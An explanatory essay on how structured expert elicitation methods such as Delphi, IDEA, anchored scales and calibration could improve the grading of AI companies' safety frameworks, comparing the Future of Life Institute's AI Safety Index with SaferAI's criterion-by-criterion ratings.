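# Structured expert elicitation for grading AI developers' safety practices

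## How AI developers' safety practices are graded today

Structured expert elicitation is a family of fixed, documented procedures for questioning experts and combining their answers. Risk analysts use it when a decision has to be made with little data, and when an ordinary committee would give too much weight to whoever speaks first or has the highest rank. How responsibly an AI company handles safety is a question of this kind, because no instrument measures it and much of the relevant evidence stays inside the company. Several organisations still publish grades, and the best known are averages of letter grades that members of a small expert panel submit privately.

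Much of what the graders read is a company's safety framework, its published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its AI models. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes these policies as dealing mostly with catastrophes such as biological attacks or loss of control over an AI system. They set out which model capabilities would bring a catastrophe closer, how the company tests for those capabilities, which safeguards it must have at each level, and who checks that it complies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists among their recurring parts a promise to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards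 are ready.

Outsiders grade companies' safety practices because each company otherwise writes its own framework, decides how much risk is acceptable and judges whether it has complied. Alaga and colleagues hope that public grades will expose weak spots, make companies compete on safety and give regulators some practice. Regulators may need that practice because California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, but what counts as a violation is still unclear, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Companies have also retreated from earlier commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, which reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) sharply criticized.

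### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of its *AI Safety Index* since November 2024. The third edition (2025) covered eight companies. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, added the French developer Mistral as the ninth.

Institute staff began by choosing 37 indicators, 35 of them from the previous edition. An indicator is a topic on which staff collect facts, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its safeguards, or how its main model did on a particular safety benchmark. Staff sorted the indicators into six domains: information sharing (ten indicators), current harms (nine), risk assessment (six), and safety frameworks, existential safety and governance (four each). They then picked the companies, largely by their April 11 ranking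 on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models.

Staff then gathered company documents, press reports and benchmark results up to June 3, 2026, and emailed each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Answering the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a company that doesn't respond can lose marks on that indicator and also because reviewers have less evidence about its practices. Staff put the results into grading sheets that showed the companies side by side under each indicator. They added notes on Chinese regulation, the EU's code of practice and US state laws, and told the reviewers to treat the notes on EU and US rules as context, not as thresholds.

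The sheets went to a panel of seven reviewers. Five are professors who work on AI: Stuart Russell, Sharon Li, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. Robert Trager, who joined for this edition, directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded the advocacy group Encode. The institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Not every reviewer graded every domain, but in each domain they took on, they gave every company one letter grade. The sheets contained grading scales with absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A, or an F. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could treat the lack of an independent audit as decisive for risk assessment while another gave it little weight.

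Each letter grade has a value on the US grade-point scale (A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, and so on down to 0 for F). For each company, the institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight. It published the averages and kept the individual grades confidential.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
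|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
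| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall letter grades depend on the rounding rule. The institute calls the grade-point values boundaries, and the published scores and letters fit a rule that gives each company the highest letter whose value it has reached. Anthropic's 2.66 is therefore a C+, since a B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute gives it a C in the table but a C+ in the paragraph introducing the table. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise Anthropic to a B- and xAI and DeepSeek to a D-. Mistral would then be the only company with an F, whereas the institute lists as a key finding that three companies fail, one each from the United States, China and Europe.

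A single reviewer can also make a difference at this scale. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade there by a full letter, the company's overall score would rise by 1/42, or about 0.024. That is roughly the gap between OpenAI's score and a C+, and more than twice the gap between Z.ai in fifth place and Alibaba Cloud in sixth.

### What the Index shares with a structured protocol

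Many elements of structured expert elicitation are already in place. All reviewers read the same evidence in the same layout, on sheets that the institute publishes, and they grade on absolute scales. The institute describes no panel meeting before the grades came in, so reviewers presumably scored on their own, though the method does not state this. Written reasons for the scores, known as rationales, seem to have been optional, since according to the detailed method reviewers "could provide brief justifications". The published text quotes these rationales without names.

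Other parts do not appear in the published method, which doesn't prove that none of them happened. The largest gap is between the evidence and the letter. Thirty-seven indicators for nine companies make 333 cells, and a reviewer who graded every domain would have turned them into 54 letters. Nobody scored the cells. Two reviewers who both gave a company a C may have reached it for opposite reasons, and a reader has no way to tell. (Scoring all 333 would cost the reviewers a good deal more time.)

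The method also has no step in which reviewers see one another's grades or reasons and then reconsider. Such a step could have helped in the governance domain, where some companies have almost no public record. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" for these companies, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. These two interpretations of the same missing evidence call for different grades. A convenor could have quickly settled which one the whole panel should use, but without that step the average mixes both.

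The institute also reports no test of how well its reviewers judge, whether on questions with known answers or in any other way. Each reviewer submits a single letter grade without a range or a statement of confidence, and the institute publishes the mean without the spread, so readers cannot tell whether seven reviewers agreed on an F or were nearly split. The institute acknowledges part of this problem, noting a tension between letting experts weight indicators as they see fit and keeping grades consistent across panellists and domains.

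### Scoring criterion by criterion

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, instead uses many small scores and no outside panel. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed only the safety frameworks of twelve companies, reasoning that a model card or research paper may record a practice the company has since dropped. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

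Each criterion comes with a checklist. One item asks whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from biological weapons. The scorer chooses among seven values: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at both ends. At the low end, this is because distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing scores in the middle. Phrases like "we may consider" earn lower scores than "we will". The team set and published a weight for each criterion in advance, so scorers cannot change the weights while grading.

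One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions, and a second did it for governance. Two more then checked that the reasons for all the scores were sound and that similar passages from different companies had received similar scores. The team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. The twelve companies received 780 scores in total. For each score, SaferAI published the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, which together run to more than 100,000 words.

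The scores are low. Anthropic leads with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median is 18%, and Cohere comes last with 8%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues present the benchmark as aspirational, since it comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices.

The individual scores are easy to check, much easier than the Index's. But the two checkers started from a colleague's score, and people tend to stay near a number they have already seen. Few disagreements remained after several passes, but that is no evidence that two people scoring from scratch would have agreed. The team also discloses that SaferAI has a conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third with 24%.

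The two graders can be compared fairly directly on safety frameworks, because that domain of the Index uses SaferAI's four headings and SaferAI shared its underlying evidence with the institute, whose own panel assigned the grades. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but the panel placed Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-), while SaferAI placed Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%). Stelling and colleagues noticed a similar reversal against an earlier edition of the Index and attributed it to their focus on explicit commitments, whereas the Index also considers research output and other evidence. That explains less in a domain with the same headings, though some of the difference may come from timing, since the companies revised their frameworks between the two gradings. The graders differ much more on how high the scores are than on the order. The panel gave Anthropic's framework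 a B-, while SaferAI gave it 34%.

The percentages above predate SaferAI's latest update to its ratings, which the Future of Life Institute dates to July 2026. For Anthropic, the percentages are based on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The rating method has probably changed less than the scores. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described 65 criteria and the same percentage scale in July 2025, and Stelling and colleagues write that they keep the method fixed so that scores remain comparable over time.

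### Reliability, validity and defensibility

How good either set of grades is depends on which of a few criteria one uses to judge it.

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel gradings of the same evidence agree. One could test the Index's reliability by giving the June 2026 sheets to another seven qualified people and comparing their grades with the original ones.

Validity is how far a grade measures what it claims to measure, and a panel can agree perfectly on a grade that measures the wrong thing. One Index indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Seven reviewers will easily agree on who endorsed it, but that doesn't show whether a company that declined is run less safely. SaferAI's criteria have a similar problem. They register whether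 a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is a good one, so a company can score well for having a danger threshold that is set far too high. Mistral also questioned the Index's validity after placing last. It told the news agency AFP, in a story that ran as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, that the Index's framework does not suit its way of developing models, which it releases for others to download and modify.

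A grader is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the claims they give an 80% chance turn out to be true. Index reviewers don't state their confidence, so nobody can measure their calibration.

A grade is defensible if its issuers can show their evidence, their reasons and the rule they used to get from the evidence to the grade to a company that disputes it, in enough detail for a third party to retrace the steps. SaferAI does well by this standard, because a company that objects to a 25% can look up the sentence that earned it. A company that objects to an F in governance from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) can challenge the facts on the sheet and read a few anonymous remarks, but it cannot find out how any reviewer weighed the four indicators. Small inconsistencies also make grades harder to defend.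 For example, the web version of the Index gives a scale of five whole letters, but the published grades depend on pluses and minuses.

Averaging helps with only one of the two kinds of error that a panel makes. Write reviewer *i*'s grade as $g_i = T + b + e_i$, where $T$ is the grade the evidence deserves, $b$ is a bias that the whole panel shares, and $e_i$ is that reviewer's own deviation, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the individual deviations are independent of one another, the average of $n$ reviewers has an expected squared error of

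$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The second term, the panel's scatter, shrinks as reviewers join, while the first stays the same. In an invented example, reviewers' grades scatter by 0.7 points and share a bias of 0.5 points toward harshness. A single reviewer is then typically off by 0.86 points and a panel of seven by 0.57, but adding 93 more reviewers only lowers the error to 0.50.

How much the reviewers' grades vary in the Index is unknown because the individual grades are confidential. The reviewers could share errors for at least two reasons. All seven rely on the same sheets, so any fact that staff missed is missing for all of them. The institute also recruited people who work on alignment, control and governance, several of whom have warned publicly about extreme risks from AI. Judging by their published biographies, no one on the panel takes the dismissive view of those risks that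 the reviewers attribute to Mistral's leadership. Averaging the grades cannot settle whether this makes the panel biased, as a sceptic would say, or expert, as the institute would.

Because different reviewers may have graded different domains, differences in grades between domains may partly reflect differences between reviewers. Existential safety has the lowest grades in the Index. The companies' plans may well be that poor, and the panel's comments are scathing, but stricter reviewers in that domain would produce the same pattern.

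### Protocols that go further, and a proposal to use one

Delphi is a protocol in which experts answer privately, see anonymous feedback on how the group answered, and revise their answers over one or more rounds. This gives an expert who has misread the evidence a chance to notice and correct the mistake without backing down in front of a more senior colleague.

IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method in which experts make private estimates, discuss their differences, and then make second private estimates. A facilitator who does not score runs the discussion, and the convenor pools the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

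Risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model scores experts on calibration questions, whose answers the convenor knows or will soon know. Experts whose stated ranges prove accurate and narrow then get more weight in the pooled answer (performance weighting), whereas the Index gives every reviewer in a domain the same weight (equal weighting).

Alaga and colleagues applied the first of these protocols to safety frameworks in 2024. Their rubric has seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff who carry out the framework, transparency, and external scrutiny. Graders give the framework a letter from A to F, including E, on each criterion. A C, for example, means that the framework satisfies the core of the criterion, has notable room for improvement, and reflects an effort just short of what the stakes demand. They advise against a single overall grade,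 arguing that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise, though a plain average would make it look respectable. The Index takes such an average across its domains, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing partly offsets its D+ for existential safety.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric, including surveys and audits. In a survey, independent experts grade each criterion, ideally giving reasons and key uncertainties, and the organisers report the average and the variance. The Future of Life Institute does something similar, but Alaga and colleagues want more than twenty respondents and would publish the variance. In an audit, graders work inside the company, where they sign confidentiality agreements, interview staff and read internal documents. An audit is the best way to learn whether a company follows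 its own framework, but it is slow and works only if the company cooperates.

Their Delphi study falls between the two in effort. Participants fill in the survey, receive the pooled grades with an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and may then change their grades. The organisers can, but need not, repeat the cycle until the group agrees. The workshop makes the design nearly the same as IDEA. Alaga and colleagues expect it to make graders consider arguments they had missed. They also expect scheduling problems and low response rates, and worry that participants will move towards the best-known expert's view instead of following the best argument.

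There is little sign that anyone has used structured expert elicitation to grade safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues class the rubric as one of two sets of criteria that were published without being applied. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute named these comparable projects: SaferAI's ratings, two trackers by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, an OECD review of company disclosures and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. It describes none of them as a Delphi study.

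## Turning a broad grade into questions experts can answer

Anyone who wanted to run a structured protocol on safety frameworks would first have to decide what to ask. The question "What grade does this framework deserve?" combines too many judgments. To answer it, a reviewer has to remember what the document contains, guess whether the company will follow it, decide how much protection the risk calls for, and convert all of that into a letter grade. Two reviewers can disagree at any of these steps.

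### Facts, forecasts and value judgements

Some questions about a company's safety practices are factual, such as whether its framework names someone who can halt a deployment, which anyone can check by reading the document. Others are forecasts, such as whether the company will publish a promised risk report by 31 March, which will be known by 1 April. Others are value judgements, such as whether the company's effort is enough for the stakes.

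Factual questions and forecasts have true answers that observation eventually reveals, but no observation can settle a value judgement. Two reviewers can agree on every clause of a framework and on the probability of every bad outcome, and still disagree about whether the company does enough, because one would accept a small yearly chance of catastrophe in return for faster medical research and the other wouldn't.

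Real criteria often mix these kinds of question. In the rubric by Alaga and colleagues, who is responsible for implementing the framework is mostly a factual question, how likely the company is to comply is a forecast, and whether the safety margins are "adequate" is a value judgement. Their credibility criterion is harder to classify. It concerns how likely the framework would be to keep risks at an acceptable level if the company adhered to it, and "acceptable" is a value judgement. Once somebody has put a number on "acceptable", the remaining question has a true answer, but the convenor will never learn it, because the question assumes perfect adherence and concerns disasters that may never happen. Experts can still estimate the probability, but nobody can use the question to test them.

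The kind of question also determines what a convenor should do when experts disagree.

| Kind | Example | What settles it | What to do with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Does the framework name someone who can halt a deployment? | The document | Send the scorers back to the passage |
| Forecast | Will the company publish its promised report by 31 March? | What happens by the deadline | Pool the probabilities |
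| Value judgement | Is this effort enough for the stakes? | Nothing | Report the spread and the reasons |

If one reviewer finds a named person in the document and another finds none, averaging their answers is certainly wrong. Either someone has misread the page or the question is ambiguous. Averaging makes sense for forecasts, where individual errors partly cancel. For a value judgement, the average only describes the panel's opinion, and reporting just a D+ would hide from readers that the panel was split between B and F.

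Delphi can handle all three kinds. Its rounds of feedback let experts correct a misreading, share information that bears on a forecast, or explain why they find a level of risk intolerable. But when a Delphi panel converges on a value judgement, this shows greater agreement, not greater accuracy. IDEA is meant for a narrower range of questions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, says that structured protocols should address "scientific questions (not value judgments)" and that experts should answer in probabilities and quantities.

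The classical model is the strictest about questions. It gives more weight to experts who did well on calibration questions, which only makes sense if the question of interest also has a true answer that better experts come closer to. A reviewer who has been good at predicting when companies publish their reports should get more weight on the next such prediction, but not on how many deaths are acceptable. The model also usually works with quantities and ranges, so a convenor would reword the forecast above as "How many days after its next major release will the company publish the risk report?"

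### One indicator, rewritten

The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks on four indicators, including risk governance. Its one-line definition of risk governance covers clear risk ownership, independent oversight, a safety-oriented culture, and transparent disclosure of both the company's approach and its incidents, though the grading sheets explain each indicator's scope further. The definition raises at least four questions, and even "clear risk ownership" is hard to turn into a question experts can answer.

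One reviewer could take "ownership" to mean a clear organisation chart, so that a company does well if its framework makes a named officer responsible for risk. Anthropic stands out on that reading, as Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median company in their sample got zero. Another reviewer could take "ownership" to mean power, and ask whether that officer could stop a release that the chief executive wants. A company whose risk officer only gives advice would then do well with the first reviewer and badly with the second, even though both readings fit the definition.

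The panel's published comments suggest that several reviewers cared about who holds power within a company. They objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. In its recommendations to Google DeepMind, the institute noted that it is unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executives. The one-line definition doesn't mention the power to halt deployment.

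Hemming and colleagues advise convenors to fix the time, the place, the units and the required precision in the question itself, and to remove wording that experts could read in different ways. Following that advice, the question might become:

> On 3 June 2026, did the company's published safety framework name a person or body, other than the chief executive, with the power to stop the public release of a model on safety grounds? If so, who could overrule that person or body?

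Scorers would also need a few notes. The published framework is the version on the company's website on that date, plus any document it incorporates by reference, so interviews and blog posts don't count. A job title or the name of a committee counts as naming someone, but "leadership" and "relevant teams" don't. Someone who can only recommend stopping doesn't count as having the power to stop. Each scorer copies out the passage that supports the score.

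The answers can then go on an anchored scale, which describes each level in words so that scorers don't have to decide for themselves what a 2 means.

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | It names nobody who decides or advises on release |
| 1 | It names a person or body that advises, or that decides without a stated power to stop a release |
| 2 | It names a person or body that can stop a release, but executives can overrule the decision |
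| 3 | It names a person or body that can stop a release, and only the board or an outside body can overrule the decision |
| 4 | As for 3, and the company must publish any decision to overrule |

Even this scale needs a trial run. Without the words "other than the chief executive", a company where only the chief executive can stop a release would score a 3, since only the board can overrule that person. The comment that OpenAI's leadership can override the advisory group fits a 1 if the group only makes recommendations and a 2 if it can stop a release until someone overrules it. Scorers would have to settle that from the framework's text. The comment that xAI has no defined decision-making authority points to a 0, provided that nobody has an advisory role either.

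The scale also contains value judgements, such as that a board veto is better than an executive one and that publication deserves an extra point. An anchored scale makes these choices explicit at the design stage instead of leaving them to each reviewer, so a company can see and dispute them before anyone is graded.

The same topic calls for both a forecast and a value judgement, and the convenor should ask for them separately. The forecasting question could be whether the company will publish, by 30 June 2027, an outside reviewer's report on whether it followed its framework. In IDEA, experts answer such a question with their lowest and highest plausible probabilities and then their best guess. They give the best guess last because people who start with it tend to stay close to it. The value question could be whether the stopping power described in the framework is strong enough for the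 models the company now sells.

The tiers proposed by Alaga and colleagues would suit that last question poorly as they stand, because each letter covers both room for improvement and effort relative to the stakes. A framework might leave only minor room for improvement by industry standards and still fall far short of what the stakes require, so one grader could give it a B and another a D. Alaga and colleagues concede that the middle tiers may be hard to tell apart, and asking only about the stakes at this step would remove one cause of that difficulty.

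### What detailed rubrics do to agreement

Education researchers have studied this problem longest, because teachers have to grade essays and projects that have no single right answer. They define a rubric as a list of criteria for a piece of work, with several levels of quality described for each. Graders score each criterion separately with an analytic rubric and give one overall score with a holistic rubric.

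*The use of scoring rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007) reviewed 75 studies. In most of them, raters using a rubric gave exactly the same score 55% to 75% of the time, and scores within one level of each other more than 90% of the time. Agreement was better with analytic rubrics written for the particular task, and better still when raters had training or worked examples. Jonsson and Svingby also concluded that a rubric doesn't make a judgement valid by itself. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) similarly concluded that rubrics can lead to "a relatively common interpretation of student performance", and called for more rigorous studies and more attention to validity.

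Agreement within one level means less when a scale has few levels. On a five-letter scale, a B and a C are within one level, as are a D and an F. The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) notes that most rubrics have three to five levels. The Index uses 13, from A+ to F, so its reviewers have many more ways to disagree, though each one-level disagreement matters less.

Two Swedish experiments compared analytic and holistic grading, which makes them more useful here than averages across studies. Swedish schools use teachers' grades to select pupils for further education, although teachers often disagree and earlier attempts to bring their grades closer had failed. In a pilot study, *Analytic or Holistic*, Jönsson and Balan (2018) randomly assigned 24 teachers to one method or the other and compared their grades and the reasons they gave. *Analytic or holistic?* (Jönsson,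 Balan and Hartell, 2021) repeated the experiment with 74 teachers of English or mathematics. Teachers who graded analytically agreed with each other more, and the difference was clear and statistically significant in English but weaker in mathematics. Safety frameworks are probably closer to English essays than to mathematics tests, but a study of 74 schoolteachers is limited evidence of how a panel of AI researchers and governance experts will grade.

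Specifying questions closely can also do harm. Lind Pantzare's *Interrater reliability without external control* describes some consensus that constrained tasks and tightly specified rubrics raise agreement if field-tested, and that training the judges also helps. But a tightly constrained task may no longer capture the whole skill the examiner wants to assess. SaferAI's criteria, which record whether a commitment exists, could likewise miss part of what graders want to assess.

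Shared criteria don't guarantee agreement either. *Same grade for different reasons, different grades for the same reason?* (2024), an interview study of ten examiners of undergraduate theses, starts from the widely accepted finding that common criteria and standards do not produce consistent grades for such complex work. Examiners interpret the rubric differently and have their own views of what makes a good thesis. Safety reviewers surely have their own views of what makes a good safety framework, too.

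### Yes-or-no scoring of AI companies

The closest evidence comes from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. It splits transparency into 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) gave several reasons for yes-or-no scoring in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, including that narrow criteria leave less room for subjectivity and that simple indicators overlap less.

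Two members of the team independently scored each of ten companies and agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 answers. Since there are only two possible answers, they would have agreed on many by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The raw agreement rate was nearly the same in 2024, at 85.3%.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest edition, rewrote the indicators and scored 13 companies. Each indicator now has a name, a short definition, notes on which practices would satisfy it, and an example of a disclosure that would earn the point. Outside researchers and an advisory board reviewed the indicators. The companies submitted reports about themselves, except in six cases where the team gathered the information by searching with AI agents and checking the results by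 hand. Two scorers again worked independently, agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 answers, and settled the rest by discussion. Some scores then changed because of replies from the companies.

The average company score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100. If both scorers awarded points at about that rate, they would agree by chance 52% of the time, which makes kappa for 2025 roughly 0.78. The same approximation gives 0.68 for 2023, close to the published figure. The scorers still disagreed on about 11 indicators per company. If those disagreements fell in random directions, the two totals for a company would typically differ by about three points. That is much smaller than the gap between the top group, which averages 78, and the middle group, which averages 36, but it could change the order of companies within a group.

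This agreement is considerably better than education studies usually report, and it came from carefully defined indicators. It doesn't prove that the definitions caused the improvement after 2024, because the indicators and some of the companies also changed. It also doesn't carry over to every safety question, since scorers can agree much more easily on whether a company has disclosed its risk thresholds than on whether those thresholds are low enough. Scorers still disagreed on about one answer in ten, so a convenor shouldn't assume that they will agree on factual questions.

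Rewriting indicators makes scores harder to compare from year to year. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter, so this may account for part of the fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training. A convenor who improves the wording every year should score a few companies on both versions to see how much the new wording changes the scores.

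### Scoring the parts before the whole

A panel that scores parts of a developer's safety practices still has to turn those scores into an overall grade. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), by Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposes a way to do this called the mediating assessments protocol, written for company boards deciding on things like acquisitions. Mediating assessments are scores for a handful of key attributes, which are based on the raw evidence and inform the final decision.

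The decision-makers list these attributes before they look at the case. People then assess each attribute on its own evidence, as independently as possible of the others, and where they can they compare the case with a group of similar cases. The decision-makers discuss the case as a whole only after all the scores are in. They can then use their intuition to reach an overall judgement, which may differ from the average of the scores.

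The purpose is to limit the halo effect, in which one strong impression influences other judgments. A reviewer who has just read about a company suppressing dissent may find its threat models less convincing as a result. On safety frameworks, a panel using the protocol could score all nine companies on risk identification, then all nine on risk analysis, and so on. Reviewers would not judge any company as a whole until the end. Comparison with similar cases is harder, since nine companies make a small reference group and four of them have no framework. Risk policies from aviation or nuclear power could fill the gap, if reviewers knew them well enough.

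An interview that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s inspired the protocol. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one at a time, using factual questions about their past lives, and then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the army's old free-form interview had, and the closed-eyes rating did about as well as the sum. That suggests intuition is much more useful after someone has assessed the parts than before. But this evidence comes from hiring, where one can later check how the recruit performed. The case for using the protocol in boardrooms rests largely on analogy, as it would in safety grading.

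The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index already does part of this by grading six domains, but its overall grade is an average that no reviewer has endorsed.

### The case for grading the whole

Defenders of holistic grading would say that the parts of a safety programme work together, and that adding up separate scores misses this. For example, the institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy itself was reasonable but marked the company down because it had actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement. A checklist with separate rows for the policy and the track record would give credit for the policy and none for the record. The reviewers sensibly judged that the record made the policy worth less, which adding up the rows would not have shown.

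Some interactions can go into the formula. Alaga and colleagues suggest multiplying their three categories instead of averaging them. On a four-point scale, a framework that scores 4 for effectiveness, 4 for adherence and 1 for assurance has the same average as one that scores 3 on each. Multiplied, the scores come to 16 and 27, so the weak link costs the first framework its tie. Their tentative version also gives each category a weight, but as written the weights have no effect on the ranking, because

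$$(w_1E)(w_2A)(w_3S) = w_1w_2w_3 \cdot EAS,$$

and every company's score grows by the same factor. To make effectiveness count for more, one would have to raise it to a power. A formula can also only contain the interactions that its designers thought of.

The argument from tacit expertise is harder to answer. Someone who has worked in safety for twenty years may notice that a framework is evasive without being able to point to the sentence that makes it so. Alaga and colleagues list the use of such hard-to-articulate judgement as an advantage of expert surveys, and they warn that a rigid questionnaire may miss context. If this kind of insight is real, an expert who has it should forecast a company's behaviour better than a checklist does, and a convenor can test that. In fields where outcomes are known, comparisons going back to Paul Meehl's work in the 1950s have mostly found that simple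 formulas do as well as expert impressions or better. There are no such results for AI safety, and the argument is strongest for value judgements, which cannot be tested.

Checklists also reward documents over conduct. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, and concluded that scores depend heavily on the effort companies put in. This is mostly appropriate for a transparency index, since a company that discloses more is more transparent, but it is a weakness in a safety index because a company could quickly add the missing sentences to its framework and change nothing else. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture.

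Holistic panels have this problem too. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, yet each got a D- in that domain, partly for signing general safety commitments that one reviewer dismissed as generic. Forecasts protect against this better, because only the company's conduct can resolve them. Pairing every question about what a policy contains with one about whether the company has ever used it also gives better protection.

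The two approaches can also be combined. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face elicitation. At that rate, an expert would need at least 29 days to score nine companies on all 65 of SaferAI's criteria, but about two days to score them on four headings. Scoring a passage may be quicker than estimating a quantity, but probably not fifteen times quicker. Pairs of trained staff can answer the factual questions, as the Stanford team does, leaving the panel's time for forecasts, value judgements and a final overall grade. The convenor could then publish that grade beside the formula's grade. If the two differ by a full letter or more, the reviewer would have to write down what the formula left out.

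## Collecting independent first-round scores and measuring agreement

Each reviewer first answers the questions alone, before hearing what the others think. Because they have not yet influenced one another, these first answers are the best evidence a convenor will get of how far the reviewers agree. The answers are more useful if each reviewer also reports how sure they are.

### Asking for a range

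IDEA breaks a question about a quantity into four steps. To estimate how many days after its next major release a company will publish its risk report, a reviewer would answer:

> 1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number of days?
> 2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number of days?
> 3. Realistically, what is your best guess?
> 4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and your highest?

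A well-calibrated reviewer's 70% ranges contain the truth about seven times in ten. Hemming and colleagues use words like "plausible" to discourage uselessly wide ranges, since a reviewer asked for the lowest possible number could always answer zero. Confidence has a floor of 50% because someone who puts 40% on a range believes the truth is probably outside it, and experts rarely mean that.

Reviewers will choose different confidence levels, which makes their ranges hard to compare. The convenor therefore stretches or shrinks each range to a common level, usually 80% or 90%:

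$$L' = B - (B-L)\frac{S}{C}, \qquad U' = B + (U-B)\frac{S}{C}.$$

Here $L$, $U$ and $B$ are the reviewer's lowest number, highest number and best guess, $C$ is the stated confidence and $S$ is the common level. Suppose one reviewer answers 10, 70 and 30 days with 60% confidence, and another answers 20, 60 and 30 days with 90% confidence. At the 80% level, the first range becomes 3 to 83 days and the second 21 to 57. The original ranges were 60 and 40 days wide, but the rescaled ones are 80 and 36, so the reviewers differ in certainty much more than you would think from the original ranges. If rescaling pushes a range past a natural limit, such as zero days, the convenor cuts it off there.

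The rescaling formula is a convenient approximation. If an expert's belief follows a bell curve, a 50% range has to become 1.9 times as wide to cover 80%, but the formula makes it only 1.6 times as wide. Hemming and colleagues say that fitting probability distributions instead makes little difference to the graphs experts see, and they let experts correct a rescaled range that doesn't match their belief.

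Participants state their own confidence level, which the analyst then converts to another one, because people seem to be less overconfident when they choose the level themselves. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies in which 21, 24 and 34 experts predicted either rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. Overall, the experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in previous studies. In the last two studies, the four-step question did 0.61 standard deviations better than a version that fixed the confidence level in advance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the advantage could be negligible or very large.

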